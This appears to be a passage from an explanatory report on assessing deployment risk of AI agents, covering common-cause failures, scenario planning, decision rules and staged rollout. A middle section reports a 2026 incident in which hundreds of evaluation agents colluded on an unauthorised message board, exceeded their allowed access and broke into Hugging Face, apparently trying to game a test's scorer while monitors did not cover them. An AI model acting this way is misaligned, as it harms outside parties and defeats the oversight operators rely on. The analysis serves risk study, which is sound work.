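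Engineers have long dealt with this problem in backup systems. Suppose a plant has three alarms, each of which fails to sound in 1% of emergencies. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million emergencies. But they may share a power supply, a manufacturer or a technician who sets them all wrongly. A common way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each alarm's failures comes from a cause that disables all the alarms together. With q as the failure rate of one alarm:

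chance that all three fail ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)³

If β is 10%, the result is about one in 1,000, or 1,000 times the result under independence. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so adding a fourth alarm of the same type would hardly reduce it.

Copies of an AI model have more in common than three alarms do. They have the same training and usually the same instructions, and they often run on the same servers. All the copies therefore share any flaw found in one. If they can also communicate, one copy's error can cause another's.

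### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 involved both kinds of dependence. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone, but a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later took part in the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly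 to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached a solution. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The counts are approximate. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They focused on 7–13 July, although related activity began earlier and continued afterwards.

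The agents' behaviour had several shared causes. One was that some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Most of the agents also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, the agents found one another through an internal software service that they could all access.

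The missing safeguards also had a common cause, which was that this was an internal test of the models' full ability. The models ran without some of the protections that surround OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's monitors for models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An analyst who had treated these safeguards as independent, each with its own small chance of failing, would have been wrong about all of them. The accident was caused by the test itself, which tried to find a limit by pushing the system towards it.

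OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These three factors were linked, so they were more likely to occur together than if they had been independent. An agent with an impossible task had more reason to look for a way round it, and a persistent agent kept looking for longer. Both were therefore more likely to find the board and read other agents' messages.

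It's also hard to call the message board rare, because agents had already built one during training in May. OpenAI removed it in early July, when it rebuilt the affected service after an outage, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new one. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI believes this made the idea of building another more obvious to it.

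It is less clear whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. The technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks that the test environment's controls were meant to address, and describes the controls as reflecting the company's understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. The report doesn't establish which scenarios the company had considered beforehand, or whether they included cooperation between agents. There had been warnings, though. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't recognise the board's significance. A list of near misses, like the one Paté-Cornell recommends, would have included the May incident.

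### A gap that wider ranges can't close

Suppose an analyst had tested such agents one at a time before July and found that 0.1% of them tried to attack an outside company. For 20,000 agents, the loss formula would then predict 20 attempts. A very pessimistic error rate of 3.5% would raise this to 700, about the number of agents that joined the real attack. But the scenario would still be wrong, because it would describe 700 agents that each start from nothing and work alone.

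The real agents shared what they found. One discovered a way in, another reproduced it and hundreds then used it. Some sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work. The harm from one agent's misbehaviour therefore depended on how many others were misbehaving. The loss formula can't capture that effect, however wide the analyst makes the ranges, because it only multiplies the number of errors by the cost of each.

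The number of misbehaving agents wasn't a fixed share either, because agents recruited one another. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Others read the messages and refused. A simple model of recruitment, borrowed from the study of epidemics, assumes that each agent that joins draws in R others on average. If R is below 1 and there are plenty of agents left to recruit, one initial agent leads to an average total of:

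total = 1 / (1 − R)

| Agents that each one recruits (R) | Average total from one initial agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

When R is 1 or above, recruitment can continue until few agents are left to join. Tests that run each agent alone can't measure R, because there are no other agents to recruit. A million such tests would give a very precise error rate but leave R unknown. Adding missing kinds of message to the evaluation set wouldn't solve this, since an agent could pass the test on every possible message when alone and still behave differently among other agents.

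Analysts who know about recruitment can add R to their model and test agents in groups, but there may be other gaps that nobody has noticed. To allow for those, they can start from the harm instead of the cause. Alongside its list of scenarios, the UK government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever causes them. Under the rule for chemical plants, analysts likewise assume that the vessel has emptied, without having to identify a cause.

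For the invoice agent, the analysts would assume that the largest account is empty and work out what follows, including whether the retailer can still pay its staff on Friday. They would then remove the safeguards, first one at a time and then in groups that could fail together. A $40,000 payment limit gives little protection if it is a software setting that the agent might be able to change. The agents in July gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems, so a limit set there might not have held. Keeping money in a bank account for which the agent has no credentials would limit the loss more reliably.

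OpenAI's technical report similarly warns against assuming that any one of the company's own safeguards is fully robust, and recommends using several that overlap and are independent of one another. Independence is hard to achieve for a company that buys its AI from a supplier. If the invoice agent and the program that checks its payments both run on the same model, the analysts should count them as one safeguard and include a scenario in which both fail.

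## How do people use the three scenarios when they decide whether to deploy?

To decide whether to release the refund agent, the retailer's director has to weigh its losses against the money it saves. Suppose it would save $600,000 a year. Its yearly losses would be $12,400 in the optimistic scenario, $840,000 in the pessimistic scenario and $1.64 million in the worst case. Subtracting each loss from the savings gives the net result of full deployment. The director could also give the agent only a tenth of the requests, or leave all of them with staff.

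| | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | +$587,600 | −$240,000 | −$1,040,000 |
| One-tenth rollout | +$58,760 | −$24,000 | −$104,000 |
| No deployment | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The worst-case column includes the faulty update but not ordinary errors in the rest of the year. The middle row is based on the assumption that savings and losses both shrink to exactly a tenth.

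### Rules for choosing

The most cautious rule, often called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the retailer would not deploy the agent, because zero is better than a loss of $104,000 or $1.04 million. Savings would have to exceed $1.64 million before this rule favoured the agent, even if the faulty update had only a one in a million chance. The result also depends on how the analysts define the worst case, which for the invoice agent could be anything from $2 million to $20 million. The rule also makes no deployment look safer than it is, because staff can fail too. If a dishonest employee could approve $2 million in false refunds, the worst outcome of keeping the work with staff would be worse than that of deploying the agent.

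The statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing regrets instead. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have given in that scenario. For example, if the optimistic scenario comes true, a retailer that didn't deploy has a regret of $587,600. Savage's rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

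| | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | $0 | $240,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,040,000 |
| One-tenth rollout | $528,840 | $24,000 | $104,000 | $528,840 |
| No deployment | $587,600 | $0 | $0 | $587,600 |

The small rollout has the lowest maximum regret only because it is the one option between full deployment and none. If the director could choose any share of requests, about 36% would minimize the maximum regret, at $375,000.

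The choice can also change when someone adds an option that nobody wants, which many decision theorists consider a serious flaw. Suppose the retailer could keep its staff and handle refunds for rival companies whose agents break down. This would earn $500,000 in the worst-case scenario, when the faulty update hits the rivals too, and lose $100,000 in the other two. The retailer wouldn't choose this option, because its largest regret is $687,600, but adding it raises the best possible result in the worst-case scenario from zero to $500,000. That raises the small rollout's largest regret to $604,000, so no deployment now comes first, with its largest regret still at $587,600.

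The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best:

score = h × best outcome + (1 − h) × worst outcome

To use Hurwicz's formula, the director picks h, a number from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism. Full deployment scores highest when h is above 0.64, and not deploying scores highest when h is lower. The small rollout never scores highest, because its score is always a tenth of full deployment's. The formula leaves out the pessimistic scenario, which could be a $500,000 profit or a $1 million loss without changing any score. Testing would not show the director which h to use, because h expresses an attitude to risk.

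The director can use all three scenarios by giving each a weight and taking the average. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, full deployment is worth $176,560:

0.6 × $587,600 − 0.3 × $240,000 − 0.1 × $1,040,000 = $176,560

The small rollout is worth $17,656, less than full deployment, so the director chooses full deployment. If the three scenarios had equal weights, full deployment would lose $230,800 on average and the director would reject it.

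### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

Many scenario planners object to weighting scenarios by probability. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* defends judging scenarios by how plausible they are instead. The paper draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who thought of the future as something people construct in imagination. On that view, nobody has a complete list of possible futures, so it is unclear what total the weights of the three scenarios are shares of.

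A more practical objection is also that each scenario is only one of many possible outcomes, and the pessimistic one is unlikely. When the analysts simulated the refund agent's ordinary errors, the loss exceeded $840,000 in only about one run in 630, so a 30% weight on that scenario is far too high if it means the chance of a loss that large. The weight makes sense only if it covers a range of poor years, but then the scenario should describe a typical year in that range.

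The decision still depends on the scenarios' probabilities, even if people refuse to estimate them. If the optimistic scenario is twice as likely as the pessimistic one, full deployment makes money on average only when the probability of the worst case is below 23%. A director who fully deploys the agent to make money is then implicitly assuming that the worst case is less likely than that.

The director may only need to know whether the probability of a faulty update is above or below a break-even point. In the simulation, ordinary errors cost an average of $178,000 a year, which leaves $422,000 of the savings. A faulty update costs $1.64 million, so the agent pays for itself if such updates happen less than once in about four years. The retailer earlier considered daily chances of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, or about once in three years and once in 27 years. These are on opposite sides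 of the break-even point, so the director should ask how often the supplier's updates have failed before asking for more tests of ordinary refunds.

An average is a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the retailer, or when the tail is so heavy that the average depends mostly on an assumed cap. In those cases, the director could first rule out every option that might cost more than the retailer can survive, then compare the averages of the rest.

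### When a tenth of the requests isn't a tenth of the risk

The small rollout looks less attractive if some costs are fixed. Suppose the $600,000 is $700,000 in savings minus $100,000 for setting up the agent. A one-tenth rollout would save $70,000 but still cost $100,000 to set up, so it would lose $31,240 even in the optimistic scenario. Its largest regret would rise to $618,840, and a director who wanted to minimise regret would choose not to deploy.

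Losses may not shrink in proportion to the rollout either. If staff notice the faulty update only after about 1,640 wrong refunds, rather than after a fixed three days, a rollout with a tenth of the requests would take 30 days to reach that number and would still lose $1.64 million. Fraudsters could also keep losses high if they find out which requests go to the agent and send theirs the same way.

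### Do people take bad scenarios seriously?

All these rules assume the director believes the figures in the unfavourable columns. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested whether imagining a bad outcome makes people more realistic about their own work. In one experiment, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote either a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic story about how they would finish it. They then predicted when they would actually finish.

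The students who wrote a worst case described finishing about 0.7 days after the deadline. But they predicted that they would actually finish 1.4 days before it, almost the same as the 1.5 days predicted by those who wrote a best case. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and 20% missed it, though none had expected to.

The students rated their worst cases as less plausible than their other stories, which might explain why they ignored the worst cases. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues had 98 students write about completing their tax returns, telling some to make the story plausible and others to make it implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story predicted they would finish earlier than those who wrote an implausible one. Among pessimistic stories, plausibility made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment, writing the worst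 case before the best case hadn't helped either.

People did use pessimistic scenarios when predicting for someone else. Another 98 students each read one of the tax stories and predicted when its writer would finish. Readers of optimistic stories predicted about 22 days before the deadline, and readers of pessimistic stories predicted about 6 days before it. They overreacted to the stories, at least in the cases the researchers could check. There, readers of pessimistic stories expected the writers to finish 6 days early, but the writers finished 13 days early. Readers of optimistic stories expected 20 days, but those writers finished 11 days early.

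Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers wanted to believe that they would finish early and could overcome any obstacle. The readers had no such motive, although they knew less about the writers' circumstances. So if the retailer's own engineers write the worst case, someone outside the project should help judge it. But an outsider who reads only the worst case may give it too much weight.

### Scenarios that made forecasts worse

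Even people with no stake in the outcome can misuse scenarios. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of simulated weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. An optimistic scenario might mention good reviews, and a pessimistic one a dispute with a supplier.

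| | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The students also decided how many units of each product to make, within a total capacity of 750. Those who had read scenarios made worse production decisions, mainly because their forecasts were worse. Making 125 units of each product would have given expected sales of 696 units. A standard forecasting program given the same charts had an average error of only 10.7 units.

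The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal worked out how much variation in demand each student's stated confidence implied, and 402 of the 408 estimates were too low. The groups didn't differ significantly.

The problem seems to have come from the last point on the chart, which people tend to weight too heavily when they extend a chart by eye. In a statistical model of the results for the less variable products, a last value 10 units above the average raised the forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. The students apparently paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5. A director who reads the refund agent's scenarios just after a good week of tests might likewise find the optimistic one too convincing.

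Showing people two opposing scenarios can also push their estimates apart. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, on product demand and a stock market index, in which people forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. In principle, the opposite scenario should have made no difference, because the question was only about the given one. An expert who estimates the share of uncaught errors in a good year and then in a bad one may therefore exaggerate the gap. The retailer could reduce this risk by asking different experts for the two values.

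### Evidence that scenarios can help

Other studies found some benefit. In experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students gave wider ranges for uncertain figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests that they became less overconfident. Schoemaker argues that scenarios counteract one bias with another. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. A detailed story of failure can therefore make failure seem more possible to someone who is too sure of success. But the same effect could lead a director to give a vivid worst case too much weight.

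Schoemaker's experiment on ranges had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek used one, and found in 1996 that scenarios made psychology students more confident in long-range forecasts, such as forecasts of Chicago's murder rate. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that in such studies, confidence fell when people wrote their own scenarios and rose when researchers supplied them. In *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, Goodwin and Wright (2025) find little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts, but suggest that this may be because the scenarios were short and the forecasters had no part in writing them.

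The best evidence on professionals comes from three workshops on American transport projects, reported in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Company executives, government planners and other experts judged proposed investments in roads, railways and ports. Each expert worked through one scenario in detail and then saw what other groups had concluded from theirs. In one workshop, about 70% of the experts' judgements changed, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after.

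After working through a single scenario, experts usually became more favourable to an investment if their group found it useful in that scenario, and less favourable if the group found it wasteful. Experts who started out certain were much less likely to change their minds. In the workshop on flexibility, the share of recommendations for the least flexible plan, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had seen several scenarios. Seeing several scenarios might therefore make a director more willing to consider a small rollout. But the workshops had no control group, so discussion with other experts may have caused some of the change.

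Scenarios also can't help with causes that nobody lists. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which hospitality managers saw a diagram of possible causes of a problem, with six of the 12 causes in one branch removed. The managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it. A director who sees only a faulty update in the worst-case column may similarly assign almost no chance to other causes.

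None of these experiments tested AI risk assessors, and some of the results probably apply to them better than others. The coursework studies are most relevant to developers judging a system they built, because developers, like the students, want their work to succeed and expect to fix whatever goes wrong. But a company's assessors usually work in groups and use formal methods, which Newby-Clark and colleagues didn't study. The demand experiment is more relevant to a director who reads stories beside a chart of recent results than to analysts who calculate a loss from test data. The transport experts were professionals informing real decisions, but they could judge a new railway partly from experience with old ones. The retailer could run its own small test by having its managers write down a forecast and a decision before and after they see the scenarios, then comparing the answers.

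### What the EU asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the largest developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies only to models that may pose "systemic" risks. Its drafters assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies, which wouldn't include a retailer that uses an agent for refunds.

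Companies that sign the code agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk, but they decide how many and how detailed. They can give the required estimates of probability and severity as a probability distribution, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". The code therefore permits but doesn't require optimistic, pessimistic and worst-case totals.

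Companies use a threshold to decide whether to deploy. They define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which levels are acceptable. They may release the model only if its risks are acceptable even with a safety margin. If the risks are too high, they must restrict the release, withdraw the model or add safeguards, and then assess it again. A larger benefit wouldn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable, so this rule differs from weighing the refund agent's losses against its $600,000 in savings.

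The safety margin partly serves the same purpose as a pessimistic scenario. It must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, for improvements after the assessment and for people who get around the safeguards. It must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose past forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of two would have reason to use a margin at least that large. But the European Commission sets no figure, so two companies with the same evidence could choose very different margins.

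### How Anthropic states its conclusions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". It judges safeguards "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

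People can read these phrases very differently. Suppose, using numbers that aren't Anthropic's, that one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%. For that reader, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards don't mitigate the harm is 0.5%. For a reader who takes the same phrases to mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, nine times as high.

Ratings in words can still change with the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company also chose a wider safety margin for the filters that block dangerous requests, accepting that they would block some harmless ones. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the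 rating at "low". Anthropic still described the high-stakes risks of misalignment as low when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in a software directory. Outside evaluators use similar language. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

None of these conclusions includes three quantified scenarios. Words avoid false precision, but a reader can't tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Even wide ranges would show this. These documents all concern one company, and other developers may report their conclusions differently.

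### Releasing in stages

A director who can't choose between full deployment and none can start with limited access and decide again later. The EU's code includes this approach among its examples of safeguards, with the company expanding access as it monitors real use. A company can also limit access by type of user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

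Suppose the retailer gives the refund agent a tenth of its requests for three months, about 25,000 in total. Staff check 20,000 of the agent's decisions and find 120 errors, which narrows the 95% interval for the error rate to 0.50–0.72%. If the other parameters stay the same, the scenarios for a full year change as follows.

| Net result of full deployment | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
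| Optimistic | +$587,600 | +$580,000 |
| Pessimistic | −$240,000 | +$24,000 |
| Worst case | −$1,040,000 | −$1,040,000 |

The pessimistic scenario now shows a small profit. The worst case hasn't changed, because checking ordinary refunds gives no information about faulty updates, so a director who follows maximin would still reject the agent. The trial would also give the retailer real figures for uncaught errors and their cost, which could make the results better or worse.

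If the retailer waits, it gives up most of the savings for three months. Suppose the trial always distinguishes the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one, and the retailer stops if the pessimistic one is true. In the worst-case scenario, the trial looks fine, the retailer expands, and the faulty update arrives on a random day of the year.

| First-year net result | Full deployment at once | Three months at a tenth, then decide |
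|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | +$587,600 | +$455,390 |
| Pessimistic | −$240,000 | −$6,000 |
| Worst case | −$1,040,000 | −$806,000 |
| Average with weights of 60/30/10 | +$176,560 | +$190,834 |

The staged plan avoids nearly all of the pessimistic loss, but on average it is better by only about $14,000. A less informative trial could easily be worth less than immediate full deployment, though it may still be worth running for a director who cares more about avoiding a bad year than about the average.

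Before the trial starts, the retailer should write down what results would lead it to stop or expand the trial. Otherwise, managers who want the agent to succeed can explain away a bad result or give too much weight to the latest good one. A stopping point might be a certain number of errors in a fixed sample of checked refunds, or a daily total of refunds above which the agent switches off automatically. Companies that sign the EU code have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, and they could use these as stopping points.

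Frequent checks can undermine such a plan. Suppose the retailer tests the agent every week and expands the first time it passes. If an agent that is just bad enough to fail has a 5% chance of passing each week by luck, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once in 12 weeks. The retailer can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance and deciding only once, or by making each weekly test much stricter.

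Stopping points work best against losses that build up slowly, and do little when the whole loss happens before anyone can react, such as when an invoice agent empties a $10 million account in a few minutes. A short trial also can't rule out rare events. If a faulty update has a one in 1,000 chance of starting on any day, a 90-day trial has only a 9% chance of including one. The retailer could limit the loss from a faulty update by sending a tenth of requests to each new version first, but only if the supplier gives warning before replacing the model.

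Some failures appear only at full scale. Fraudsters may ignore an agent that handles few refunds and target it once it handles all of them. Agents may also start to cooperate only when there are many of them. Other harms are discovered too late, such as when customers give up on valid refunds without complaining. A company that lets people download its model can't withdraw the copies. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a limit on the number of customers would not have prevented it.
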